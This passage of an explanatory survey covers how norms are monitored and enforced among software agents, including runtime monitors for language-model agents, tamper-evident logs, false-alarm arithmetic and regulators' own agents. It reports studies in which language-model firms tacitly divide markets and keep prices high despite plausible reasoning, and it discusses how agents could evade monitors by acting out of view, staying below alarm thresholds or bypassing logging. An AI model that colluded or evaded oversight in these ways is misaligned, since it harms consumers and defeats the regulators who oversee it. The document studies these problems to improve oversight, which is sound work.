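A controller that blocks forbidden messages is a form of regimentation. Like the block that stops payment to the emergency plumber, it can't make exceptions, and Criado notes that whoever writes a norm can't foresee every exception. Minsky's laws can be more lenient, letting an undesirable message through and sending a copy to a manager, who then has to decide what to do.

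Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose a procedure for that decision. They argue that agents should be able to violate norms intentionally, and they distinguish four kinds of intentional violation:

| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Penalty and a review of the monitoring |
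| Justified exception | A taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Penalty waived |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images of breasts because the ban also hits cancer advice | Penalty and a review of the norm |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines don't matter to the rich | Penalty, but no influence on reform of the norm |

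The procedure first checks whether a norm applied and whether the agent broke it. It then classifies the violation using the evidence, the reasons given and whether the agent announced what it was doing. If no other category fits, the violation counts as direct. An emergency trip stays on record as a violation even though the penalty is waived, so a regulator could count such trips and change the speed limit for taxis if there were too many.

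Slavkovik and colleagues did not test the procedure, and they assume that the institution classifying violations makes no mistakes. The obvious way to exploit the procedure is to invent an emergency. They require a claimed justification to be consistent with reliable evidence, but somebody has to obtain that evidence. If each of a million taxis claimed one emergency a year and each claim took ten minutes to check, checking them all would require about 93 full-time inspectors.

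### Violations that a monitor cannot see

When agents can break norms, violations have to be detected. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) studies monitors that observe only some actions. In its example, three robots move between six offices, and a norm forbids a robot to enter an office that another robot occupies. Cameras cover only some of the corridors. In the first step, robot 1 leaves office A along a corridor with a camera, while robots 2 and 3 enter A through corridors without one. Robots 2 and 3 have both broken the norm, since A was occupied when they set off, but a monitor that relies only on the footage detects no violation.

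The monitor can find both violations by reasoning about what it did not see. In the next step, a camera shows robot 3 leaving office A. Robot 3 started in office E, so it must have moved from E to A while A was occupied. Robot 2 started in office D, from which it could reach only A or E. Both were occupied, so the monitor can prove that robot 2 broke the norm without identifying which office it entered.

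Criado and Such simulated buildings with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. The table shows the share of violations that each kind of monitor detected.

| Corridors with cameras | Footage alone | Footage and inference |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 23% |
| 40% | 31% | 52% |
| 60% | 55% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

These shares correspond to the detection probability in the deterrence condition. With cameras in 20% of corridors and no inference, a fine would have to be about nine times the gain from a violation, even if the monitor ran all day. With inference, just over four times the gain would be enough. But the simulated robots moved at random. If operators knew where the cameras were, their robots could commit violations elsewhere, and the detection rate could be much lower.

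Partial observation also makes violations of obligations harder to detect than violations of prohibitions. Seeing a forbidden action proves a violation, but an agent may have performed a required action out of view, so failing to see it doesn't prove one. A monitor that misses some actions can therefore catch a robot that enters the wrong office more easily than a robot that skips a required safety check.

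Inference also takes computing power. The exact method, which considers every combination of unseen moves, was practical only for buildings with up to five robots. The figures in the table come from an approximate method. At worst, its computation grows with the square of the number of agents, so ten times as many agents could require a hundred times as much computation.

The alternatives are to buy more sensors or, as Dastani and colleagues mention, to weaken the norm until the existing sensors can detect every violation. A cheaper sensor can be a poor choice if it cannot detect violations on its own. In Criado's smart home, a window sensor costs 1, an air conditioner sensor costs 5, and the budget is 5. The window sensor alone would detect every opening but could not establish a violation, because that also depends on whether the air conditioner was on. The air conditioner sensor would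 at least detect violations of two other norms, which forbid changing the thermostat.

### Paying agents to check one another

Alechina and colleagues propose that the agents do the monitoring and pay for it themselves. In their example, agents publish posts on a website that forbids copyrighted images and abusive comments. Submitting a post costs one token, an internal currency with no other use. The website then asks for volunteers and picks one at random to check the post before it appears. If the checker finds a violation, the website discards the post and rewards the checker.

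Suppose first that violations are accidental and that a share b of all submissions break the norm. The reward for finding a violation is 1/b tokens. If b is 20%, a checker finds a violation in one of every five checks on average and earns five tokens for it. That averages one token per check, enough for one post of its own.

Each fee goes to a randomly chosen agent, and each reward comes from a randomly chosen agent that has enough tokens, so the total number of tokens stays constant. If the website collected the fees and paid the rewards itself, a run of successful checks would add tokens to circulation and a run of unsuccessful ones would remove some. Agents have no reason to volunteer when there are too many tokens, and they can't afford to post when there are too few.

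Agents follow a threshold rule, volunteering whenever they have fewer than k tokens. Alechina and colleagues prove that if the population is large enough and agents care enough about future posts, there is a threshold at which this is approximately an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by behaving differently. Every submission gets checked, and enforcement is perfect because the model assumes that a check never misses a violation. However, in another equilibrium nobody checks anything and everyone posts freely, so the website has to announce the threshold rule and persuade enough agents to follow it.

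Perfect enforcement isn't always worth the cost, since someone has to check every post. If a post is worth 1 to its author, a check costs α and a violation does harm C, checking pays off for the system as a whole only when

C > (b + α)/b.

When α is 0.1, the harm has to exceed 1.5 if 20% of posts violate the norm, and 101 if only one post in 1,000 does.

### Deliberate violations

Now suppose that agents choose whether to violate the norm, and that a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad post is worth κ > 1. Perfect enforcement is then impossible in equilibrium, for much the same reason that the inspection game has no stable pair of fixed choices. If checkers caught every bad post, agents would stop submitting them, and checkers would earn nothing and stop checking.

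But the website can hold the share of bad submissions at any target above zero, which Alechina and colleagues call β*, by checking each submission with probability 1 − 1/κ and raising the reward for a successful checker to 1/β* tokens. For example, if κ is 2 and the target is 1%, the website has half of all submissions checked and pays a successful checker 100 tokens. A bad submission is worth 2 but gets through only half the time, so it brings in 1 on average, the same as a good submission.

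This leaves agents indifferent between good and bad posts, so something else has to keep the share of bad ones at 1%. The website tracks the actual share, β, and when it strays from the target, changes the probability of a check to

1 − β*/(βκ).

If 2% of submissions are bad, the probability that checkers catch a bad submission rises to 75%, and violations are no longer worthwhile. If only 0.5% are bad, the probability falls to zero and violations become attractive again. The system works only if there are some violations, because without them nobody would earn anything by checking. At the target, checkers catch half of the bad submissions, so 0.5% of all submissions end up as published violations.

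The formula also limits the damage if the designer misjudges the gain from a violation. If κ is really 3 and not 2, agents become indifferent when the probability of a check is two thirds, which the formula reaches at a violation rate of 1.5%. A lower target doesn't require more checks either, but it makes rewards rarer. At a target of 0.1%, a checker earns 1,000 tokens at a time, after 1,000 checks on average, which only very patient agents would find attractive.

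### New identities and collusion

A fine does not deter an agent that can leave without paying and return under another name. In this scheme, a violator instead loses only its post and the token it spent to submit it. Newcomers start with no tokens, so an agent that leaves and returns has to earn tokens by checking or wait to receive one at random. If newcomers received tokens on arrival, an agent could spend them, leave and come back for more without checking anything.

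Collusion is harder to prevent. An agent could volunteer to check posts and then approve bad ones by other agents in its group. If the group has m of the n agents, the chance that a member's post goes to another member is (m − 1)/n. Alechina and colleagues show that the website can compensate by checking more often as long as this chance is below the target β*. With 1,000 agents and a target of 1%, it can cope with a group of up to ten. Requiring three agents to approve each post raises the limit to just over 200 but triples the amount of checking. A company that ran 300 of the 1,000 agents would still be too large. A register linking agents to their operators would help, because the website could then stop a company's agents from checking one another.

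Alechina and colleagues also simulated the token economy with between 100 and 25,000 agents, using two tokens per agent, a threshold of five and a violation rate of 20%. The theory predicts the share of agents that will hold each number of tokens. With 1,000 agents or more, the distance between the predicted and actual distributions stayed below 0.005 over a million rounds. With 100 agents it was about ten times larger, which the researchers consider tolerable. Even from the most unequal starting distribution possible, the economy settled down after about five rounds per agent. These results show that tokens keep circulating in a population of realistic size, but not that agents would choose to follow the threshold rule, because the simulated agents had no alternative.

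The checkers need no supervision because the model assumes that every violation comes with evidence that others can verify almost instantly. A checker earns nothing for a false accusation and loses a reward if it overlooks a violation. The assumption may hold for a copied image, which anyone can compare with the original. It is less convincing for an abusive comment, where reasonable checkers may disagree, and Alechina and colleagues handle such cases in a separate model based on majority opinion. The evidence-based model also covers only norms that forbid a single action or its result. An obligation with a deadline, such as the database's ten-second rule, would still need a controller or another monitor that keeps track of time.

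## Machine-checked rules for language-model agents

The monitors described so far read messages in a fixed format, such as a database query that costs one unit. Agents built on language models write free text and may have hundreds of tools. But they still act by calling tools, for example to send a payment or run a program, and the software that runs the agent can log and check each call. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several systems to do this.

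### From a legal sentence to a verdict

The tighter version of the purchasing rule caps an agent's orders with one seller on one day at 500 euros, unless a named person approved "that seller and that amount" beforehand. Before a program can check this, the company has to log the agent, seller, full price and time of each order, and the author, seller, amount and time of each approval. The rule then becomes a condition that every order must meet:

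Either the agent's orders with this seller today, including this one, total at most 500 euros, or a named person has already approved this seller and at least this total.

Whoever writes the condition has to make choices that the sentence left open. The sentence refers to "that amount", but the condition also accepts approval of a larger amount. "Today" needs a time zone, because if an agent in Lisbon places orders at 21:30 and 22:30, they fall on the same day there but on different days for a seller in Helsinki.

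A runtime monitor evaluates such a condition while the agent is working. For the purchasing rule, it keeps a running total for each agent, seller and day. When an agent orders chairs for 450 euros at 10:00, the order passes. A second order for 450 euros at 15:00 brings the total to 900, so the monitor searches the approval log, finds no matching entry and reports a violation. If the monitor runs before the payment goes out, it can also hold the order.

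For each verdict, the monitor writes a signed record of the order, the total, any approval it found and the version of the rule it applied. The regulator can later replay a random sample of these records, recomputing each verdict. By the same calculation as for audits, 300 replays without a mismatch give 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the verdicts are wrong, however many orders there were. Replay repeats only the calculation, so an inspector still has to ask a manager whether she really gave an approval.

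### What a finite log can settle

A monitor has only the log to date, which limits the norms it can judge. Once the log shows 900 euros' worth of unapproved orders with one seller in a day, no later event can undo the violation. A log without such orders shows only that the agent has kept the rule so far.

Suppose instead that agents have an open-ended duty to return faulty goods. A return in the log proves that the agent did its duty for that item, but a missing return doesn't prove a violation, because the agent could still send the goods back later. If the norm sets a deadline of 14 days, the monitor can give a verdict when the deadline passes. Computer scientists call prohibitions like the spending limit safety properties and open-ended duties like the returns liveness properties.

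For some norms, no log, however long, can prove either compliance or a violation. Suppose agents must eventually answer every complaint. An unanswered complaint may still get a reply, and even if every complaint so far has one, a new complaint may arrive and go unanswered.

A deadline does not help with a norm such as "do not mislead suppliers". If an agent tells a supplier that a competitor has offered a lower price, the log contains the sentence, but whether it misleads depends on whether the offer exists and how the supplier understands it. The company can turn part of the norm into an exact condition, such as allowing an agent to quote a competing offer only if the log contains one. The agent could still mislead the supplier by quoting a real offer for an inferior product. Catching that requires a classifier, typically another language model, that estimates whether the message is misleading.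 The classifier will miss some violations and flag some honest messages.

### Three systems compared

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules much like the purchasing rule. Each rule has a trigger, a list of checks and an enforcement. When the trigger occurs and all the checks are true, the system can stop the agent, ask a person, carry out a preset action or make the language model reconsider its plan. In the paper's example, an agent that is about to transfer money must ask its user first unless the recipient is a verified family member. For the purchasing rule, the trigger would be placing an order, and the checks would be that the total is above 500 euros and that approval is missing.

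Such a rule takes only a few lines because each of its checks is a separate small program, which somebody also has to write. The checks receive the user's instruction and the agent's steps so far, so a daily total that spans several tasks would have to come from the company's payment records.

Wang and colleagues first tested handwritten rules. They gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions and report that the rules intercepted over 90% of unsafe programs. In the detailed results, the agent tried to run 422 programs and the rules flagged 333. In two categories, totaling 58 programs, the agent had not written the flaw that the instruction asked for. Without those, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them run (the same number by coincidence) because they were harmless. About one flag in six was therefore a false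 alarm, even though every instruction was risky.

The rules eliminated hazardous actions by an agent controlling a robot arm in all ten categories tested, but the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules also prevented every violation in eight driving scenarios. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the kinds of risk in the test, and the agents weren't trying to get around them.

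The results were weaker when a language model, OpenAI's o1, wrote the rules. Its rules caught 87% of risky programs and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One traffic law limits speed to 30 km/h in fog or rain, but the model's rule applied the limit only in the fast lane. Today's models are far more capable than o1 and would probably do better. A regulator would still have to test each rule, since a mistake in one affects every agent that runs under it.

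AgentBound, which Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose, puts more emphasis on evidence for outsiders. It consults three sources before each action:

- the agent's authorization, such as a spending limit
- a "constitution" of rules signed by the agent's owner
- a contract from the website or service, which describes what the action does and whether it is reversible

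Each source leads to a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. A manager's approval can satisfy a review verdict but can't override a denial. The agent and the AgentBound service then sign a receipt that identifies the exact version of every rule applied. An outside auditor can replay the decision using the receipt, the public keys and those versions of the rules.

A scheduled agent fetches the latest constitution before each run, so a change to the spending limit would take effect without anyone reauthorizing the agent. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark that measures, among other things, the share of violations that get past the system, but have not yet published results.

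The third system looks for trends across a whole population. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) defines norms as conditions on the state of the system and the actions of all its agents, such as a limit on inequality between their rewards. A detector adds up how far a measured quantity exceeds its normal level and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. Suppose orders between 450 and 500 euros normally make up 4% of purchases, the detector ignores deviations of up to one percentage point, and the threshold is six points. If the share rises to 7%, the sum grows by two points a day and triggers the alarm on the third day. The system then estimates which agents contributed most and reduces their rewards, modifies their software or restricts their communication.

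Alqithami tested the framework on simulated agents that learn from rewards, not on language models. In 96% of the 324 settings tested, a smaller share of interactions violated norms under the framework than with agents trained by a standard method. The median reduction was 11.9%, which would bring a violation rate of 10% down to about 8.8%. The median delay before detection was 71 steps. When a tenth of the agents were adversarial, the agent the framework ranked as most responsible was the right one 97% of the time.

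| | AgentSpec | AgentBound | Adaptive Accountability Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the rules | Trigger, checks and enforcement | Signed policies from three sources | Conditions on the whole system |
| Main point of checking | Before an action | Before an action | After actions, as trends emerge |
| Test | Coding, robot and driving tasks | Benchmark designed but no results yet | 87,480 simulation runs, most with up to 100 agents |
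| Main result | 91% of unsafe programs flagged | None yet | Median 11.9% fewer violations |

Only AgentSpec and AgentBound could stop the second order of 450 euros. The third system would be more useful against agents that each stay within the limit but together create an unwanted pattern.

### What signatures and tamper-evident logs prove

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular secret key signed this exact text. It doesn't stop the company from deleting a signed record, or from replacing it with a new one if the company holds the key. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. Alqithami's system uses a variant of the Merkle tree. In a Merkle tree, a program computes a short code, or hash, from each record, then hashes the hashes together in pairs, repeating this until only one, the root, remains. Changing any record changes the root. The company can prove that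 a log of a billion records contains a particular one by supplying only about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion.

A regulator can therefore hold a company to a whole day's log by keeping one short code. The regulator has to receive the code promptly, because a company with the only copy of the code could edit a record and recompute the tree. The regulator should also have the code before announcing which records it will replay, or the company could correct just those.

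The records can still be false. If an agent invents an approval and the monitor logs it, the false entry gets a valid signature and a place in the tree. Managers could prevent this by signing approvals with their own keys, but they might still sign without reading. AgentBound's guarantees also depend on the keys and the service remaining secure. If one company runs both the agent and the service, the two signatures on a receipt come from the same party.

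The log may also be incomplete. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a live system in which agents verify the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The system numbers the events in each case in sequence, so a deleted event leaves a gap. A program then checks the case's log and returns "complete" if all the evidence is there, "failed" if the log is broken or shows a violation, and "incomplete" if some evidence is missing but nothing proves a violation. Failed and incomplete cases both go to a person.

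However, an action that never entered the log leaves no gap in it, so Guda and colleagues have to assume that every action is logged. For purchases, the regulator could test that assumption by comparing the log with the bank's list of payments. A payment without a matching record would show that an agent had bypassed the monitor.

Even a complete and accurate log can record agents following the wrong rule. In the credit system, agents demanded extra checks from customers who no longer needed them, because delayed human sign-off had left an outdated policy in use. Adversarial testing did not reveal this problem, or that staff couldn't trace some logged tool calls to the decisions those calls had influenced.

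Guda and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to record events automatically, and requires operators to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties apply to creditworthiness systems from December 2027.

### False alarms at a billion actions a day

Checking a single action takes very little computing time. AgentSpec's checks took less than three milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical coding task. At three milliseconds per check, about 35 processors could check a billion actions a day. Classifiers based on language models need more computing time, but their errors are a bigger problem than the time they take.

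Suppose that agents carry out a billion actions a day and that one in every 100,000 violates a norm. A classifier detects 99% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful actions. Each day it catches 9,900 of the 10,000 violations, but it also flags 999,990 of the 999,990,000 lawful actions. The regulator therefore receives about a million alarms a day, of which about 1% are real.

With a violation rate v, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

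vd / (vd + (1 − v)f).

When violations are rare, the false-alarm rate f must be about as low as the violation rate v for half the alarms to be real. Here, that means cutting f a hundredfold, to 0.001%. The table shows that improving detection makes little difference. The last row shows the effect of adding a second check of every alarm, which keeps 90% of the real ones and dismisses 99% of the false ones.

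| Classifier | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 9,900 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 100% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 99% detection, 0.001% false alarms | 9,900 | 10,000 | 50% |
| First classifier plus a second check | 8,910 | 10,000 | 47% |

If a person needs five minutes to review an alarm, the first classifier creates enough work for about 10,500 reviewers working eight hours a day. Adding the second check reduces that to just under 200 reviewers but raises the number of missed violations from 100 to 1,090. The calculation assumes that the two classifiers make mistakes independently. If both misclassify the same unusual but honest sales phrase, the second will confirm the false alarm instead of dismissing it.

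Human review thus becomes the bottleneck. If error rates and the share of violations stay constant, twice as many actions produce twice as many alarms. In Guda and colleagues' system, about one case in five goes to a person and can take up to a week. The process it replaced handled around 100 cases a day. At that volume, people would have to review about 20 cases a day, and at 100,000 cases a day, about 20,000.

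Alqithami's system instead caps the number of alarms by raising its threshold when they come too often. This protects the reviewers' time but lets more violations through. Alqithami assumes that an adversary knows the threshold and may try to stay just below it.

Grouping alarms may work better. If 50,000 false alarms come from agents that record delivery charges in an unexpected format, one reviewer can identify the problem, and one correction to the monitor removes them all. The regulator can also reserve classifiers for norms that need them. An exact condition like the spending limit can still produce false alarms, for example when an approval reaches the log late, but the company can find and fix such causes.

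If the monitor blocks actions, false alarms also delay operators and cost them money. The monitor would stop a million lawful actions every day until somebody released them. Asking managers to confirm each one would shift the work to the companies, and managers who receive hundreds of requests a day are likely to approve them without checking them.

### Waiting until compliance is cheap

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) suggest that legislatures write an "automatability trigger" into law, so that a rule takes effect only when AI can automate compliance with it at an acceptable cost. They generally disagree with each other about how strictly to regulate AI, but they present the trigger as a way to reduce the risk of regulating too early, especially for small companies that can't afford large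 compliance departments.

Their example is a law against exporting certain AI models without authorization. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Determining whether a model falls into this category currently takes extensive work by human experts. The law would therefore start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test exists which

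- has false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each,
- costs at most $10,000 per model,
- is available to every regulated company on fair terms, and
- produces a summary that people can easily review.

These numbers are illustrative, and they suit models much better than actions. A false positive rate of 1% means about one mistake among 100 models that the law does not cover, but ten million mistakes a day among a billion lawful daily purchases. A trigger for a rule about agents should therefore limit false alarms per day and the cost per million actions.

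O'Keefe and Frazier raise several objections to their own proposal. The dangerous capability could arrive before the tool that automates compliance, in which case the law would start too late. Regulators may struggle to measure how much a tool would save companies. A malicious developer could use the pathogen test as a training signal, rewarding a model for becoming more dangerous. If only one or two companies sell the tool, they could charge high prices.

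LawAI's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter piece on the same proposal, notes that automation might not reduce some compliance costs. For example, if a law requires developers to wait six months before releasing a model, software can't shorten the wait.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect the trigger to encourage development of the compliance tool, because companies will know that a market is coming. But a company that dislikes the rule could delay it by keeping its own tool private. Public funding for the tool, or a fixed date on which the rule starts regardless, would weaken the incentive to withhold it.

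They also suggest that companies using an approved tool properly could face fewer inspections, or that a court could presume them compliant unless someone proves otherwise. A company that gave the tool incomplete or misleading information would lose this protection, so some inspections would still be needed to check what goes into the tool.

### Regulators' own agents

Regulators have begun to consider using agents in their own work. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates about 35,500 firms and is preparing to supervise some 60,000 more businesses for compliance with money-laundering rules, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), its chief executive, Rathi, said the FCA was exploring agents as a "first responder" for monitoring wholesale markets, where its data sets provide a billion rows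 a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per row would produce a million false alarms a day, though a row of market data isn't the same as an agent's action.

In July, *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report commissioned by the FCA's board, recommended a broader "agentic supervisory model". Agents would sort firms' submissions, test the evidence against the FCA's expectations and draft requests for information. They would also look for patterns that no single firm can see, such as a change in a widely used AI model that slightly worsens outcomes at many firms at once. The FCA has not yet adopted these recommendations.

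Mills also considers letting the authority's agents communicate directly with the firms' agents. This would require a way to verify each agent's identity and permissions, and might also require machine-readable data. For agents that act for consumers, he recommends verifiable mandates that state what an agent may do, within what limits, and how its owner can withdraw permission. The approval entry in the purchasing log is a simple version of such a mandate. Smaller firms might need simpler interfaces or more time.

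Mills proposes that agents could prepare supervisory actions for approval, while human supervisors remain responsible for key decisions. Human approval protects firms from unreviewed decisions only if supervisors have time to examine what they approve. Mills also warns that closer monitoring could discourage innovation unless the authority adjusts its tolerances and thresholds, which in practice means deciding which alerts not to act on.

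The FCA would also have to check its own agents. Mills wants the FCA's use of AI to meet the standards it expects of firms, and he warns that reliance on similar models can cause common failures across the financial system. If a firm's monitor and the regulator's agent run on the same language model, both may overlook the same misleading message, so their agreement would be weak evidence of compliance. The regulator could use a different model and regularly insert known violations into the data to measure how many its agents catch.

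## Regulating simulated roads and markets through indicators

When 300 driverless cars choose the quickest road at once, they jam it. Each car has made a sensible choice and broken no rule, so a monitor that checks actions one at a time finds nothing wrong. Markets can fail in the same way. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, names herding, collusion and simultaneous failure as problems that cannot be detected from any single firm's records. Reid and colleagues call this a "population-scale monitoring gap". A company can see everything its own agents do without seeing the pattern they form with other companies' agents.

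Reading the agents' reasoning may not help either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) had nine language models set prices for competing firms and compared their written reasoning with their behaviour. In markets with three firms, GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour more closely than any other model's, yet its prices stayed above the competitive level. Regulators can instead measure outcomes, such as traffic flow or market concentration, and act on those.

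### Setting tolls for 300 cars

In *Regulating Highly Automated Robot Ecologies*, Shen, Al Khemeiri and colleagues (2017) asked 48 students and research staff in Abu Dhabi to manage traffic in a simulated network with four junctions. The 300 cars represented vehicles with different owners, so the participants could not inspect or override the cars' algorithms. They could only change the toll on each road, from zero to 99 cents. They had 25 minutes to keep one indicator, the number of cars passing through a particular junction, as high as possible.

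Each car weighed the value of reaching a destination against the travel time and the tolls. The participants did not know these values, or that more cars preferred one destination. To work out how the cars would react, they had to change the tolls and watch a screen that showed every car, the number of cars on each road and each road's capacity.

Shen and colleagues varied the type of car and the limit on toll changes. "Simple" cars assumed that every road was empty and reacted only to tolls, while "adaptive" cars learned travel times from experience. Some participants could change tolls as much as they liked. Others had a budget that allowed 30 cents' worth of changes at the start and grew by 0.7 cents a second, to $10.80 over the game. Each combination had 12 participants, and the researchers also ran the simulation 12 times with each type of car and no toll changes.

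| Power to change tolls | Simple cars | Adaptive cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lowest throughput of all six conditions | Much higher than for simple cars |
| Limited | Highest throughput of all six conditions | No significant change |
| Unlimited | Lower than with limited power | No significant change |

The effect of regulatory power thus depended on whether the cars learned (p < 0.001 for the interaction). For simple cars, a small budget for toll changes moved the result from worst to best, and removing the limit lost part of that gain.

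Shen and colleagues attribute the drop to impatience. Participants with unlimited power kept adjusting tolls before the cars had responded to the last change, so they couldn't tell what each change did. A questionnaire after the game supports this. Among participants who managed simple cars, eight of the 12 with limited power correctly answered that the cars were not learning, but only one of the 12 with unlimited power did. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group. Participants with unlimited power had probably mistaken the effects of their own toll changes for learning.

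Adaptive cars are harder to understand because they react to a toll and then to one another's reactions. The same toll can therefore have different effects depending on what the regulator did before. These cars also avoided much of the congestion on their own, which left less for tolls to improve.

### Water prices and traffic warnings

In another study, Shen and colleagues asked 40 people to set the price of water for eight flats whose devices scheduled laundry, dishwashing and other tasks automatically. The residents wanted 300 units of water a day, but the supply was 180. Participants could set a different price in each of six daily periods. Under limited power, they could make at most three small price changes a day. The study measured the residents' total benefit at the end of a simulated month.

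With simple devices, limited power again produced better results than no power (p = 0.037) or unlimited power (p < 0.001). With adaptive devices, any regulation made the residents worse off (p < 0.001). This may be because the adaptive devices predicted that each period's price would be the same as on the previous day, so every price change disrupted their plans.

Shen and colleagues then repeated the toll experiment with 48 participants and a warning system. The system simulated traffic 20 seconds ahead, coloured a road red if the simulation showed too many cars there, and predicted changes correctly about 80% of the time. The warnings made little difference in three of the four conditions. In the fourth, which combined simple cars with limited power, they reduced throughput (p = 0.019). Only three of the 12 participants in that condition identified the cars' preferred destination, compared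 with nine of 12 without warnings. Shen and colleagues suggest that some participants waited for red roads instead of learning the preferred destination, and then did not know which toll to change.

The evidence against the warnings is weaker than the evidence against unlimited power. Testing four conditions makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance, and a standard correction for this would raise the p-value to about 0.08.

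All three studies used inexperienced regulators working alone on very small systems, and Shen and colleagues caution against generalising from them. A professional traffic controller might have learned to wait. The participants also knew the exact position of every car, which a city would not. Most importantly, the cars could not evade the tolls and had no norm to break, so the experiments tested whether people can steer a population using an indicator, but not whether they can detect violations.

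The method scales well with the number of cars because participants could watch the count on each road, which takes no more attention with 3,000 cars than with 300. A larger network, however, would have more roads to watch and more tolls to set.

### Two firms and two products

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the total quantity determines the price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) found that language models running two such firms tended to divide the market, each leaving one product to the other. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) added a norm and penalties to test whether a regulator could stop language models from doing this.

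Each firm can make up to 100 units a round, in any mix of products A and B. The price of each product is $100 minus half the total number of units on sale. Firm 1 makes A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. The table compares competition, in which neither firm could earn more by changing only its own quantities, with the most profitable complete division.

| | Competition | Complete division |
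|---|---|---|
| Units of its cheaper product that each firm makes | 46.7 | 60 |
| Units of its other product that each firm makes | 26.7 | 0 |
| Price of each product | $63.33 | $70 |
| Profit per firm per round | $1,444 | $1,800 |
| Concentration (HHI) | 0.54 | 1 |
| Specialisation (CV) | 0.27 | 1 |

A firm can gain in the short term by breaking a division of the market. If firm 2 makes 60 units of B, firm 1 can make 20 units of B and earn an extra $200 that round, while firm 2 loses $600. But in Lin and colleagues' experiment, agents never returned to a product they had left, even though they had no way to communicate. The researchers think the agents expected retaliation. In one run, the firms divided the market completely, and consumer surplus, the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay, fell to about 73% of its competitive level.

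The last two rows of the table show the indicators. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration in the market for one product by summing the squares of the firms' market shares. With two firms, it ranges from 0.5 for an equal split to 1 for a monopoly. The coefficient of variation (CV) measures how unevenly one firm spreads its production. With two products, it equals the difference between the two quantities divided by their sum, so a firm that makes 60 units of A and none of B has a CV of 1.

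Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare both indicators with their competitive levels and assign each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). A CV above about 0.68 for either firm is enough for tier 4.

### Warnings, fines and suspensions

The regulator in this experiment is a pair of programs that follow a "governance graph", a public file that lists the states a firm can be in, the permitted moves between them and the penalties. A firm starts as active, can move to warned, fined and suspended, and can return to active if its behaviour improves.

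Each round, a detector checks the public market data for four signals: high market concentration (HHI), a high coefficient of variation (CV), firms changing output in the same direction at the same time, and quantities that stay unusually similar. A second program checks that the graph permits a sanction, then applies and logs it. Neither program reads the agents' reasoning or changes the quantities they choose.

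Fines start at 35% of a round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A firm earning $1,800 from complete division would lose $630 to the lowest fine, leaving $1,170, which is less than the $1,444 it could earn by competing. By the deterrence condition, this fine makes division less profitable than competing if the firm expects to pay it in more than about 56% of rounds. After two rounds of recovery, a firm earns a credit that reduces its fine by one level. Suspension stops a firm's production for several rounds.

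Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this system with two alternatives. In one, the firms had no governance. In the other, each agent's prompt prohibited collusion, market division and artificially low production, and warned the agent that its decisions might be monitored, but violations had no consequences. The researchers ran each regime 90 times with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, pairing each model with itself and with the others.

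| Average result | No governance | Written prohibition | Runtime enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| HHI | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| CV of the more specialised firm | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six combinations of models. The written prohibition made little difference overall, and with GPT-5 Mini in both firms, the average tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

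The threat of fines alone was not enough. The system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it acted in 81 of the 90 runs. In Kleiman's theory of deterrence, a credible threat eventually leaves few violators to punish. Here the regulator had to keep punishing, averaging almost five fines per run. Automatic fines are easy to impose in a simulation, but real companies would contest some of them.

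### Measuring division instead of harm

The same indicators triggered the fines and determined whether the experiment counted as a success, and firms received notices with instructions to diversify. The lower tiers therefore show that firms divided the market less, but not that buyers were better off. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not report the prices buyers paid. Firms' profits fell, but partly because of the fines.

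Firms can divide a market without charging high prices. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, firms in the original experiment often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms do this with opposite products, 85 units of each product are on sale at $57.50, below the competitive price of $63.33. The firms' CV of 0.88 would still put them in the tier for severe collusion.

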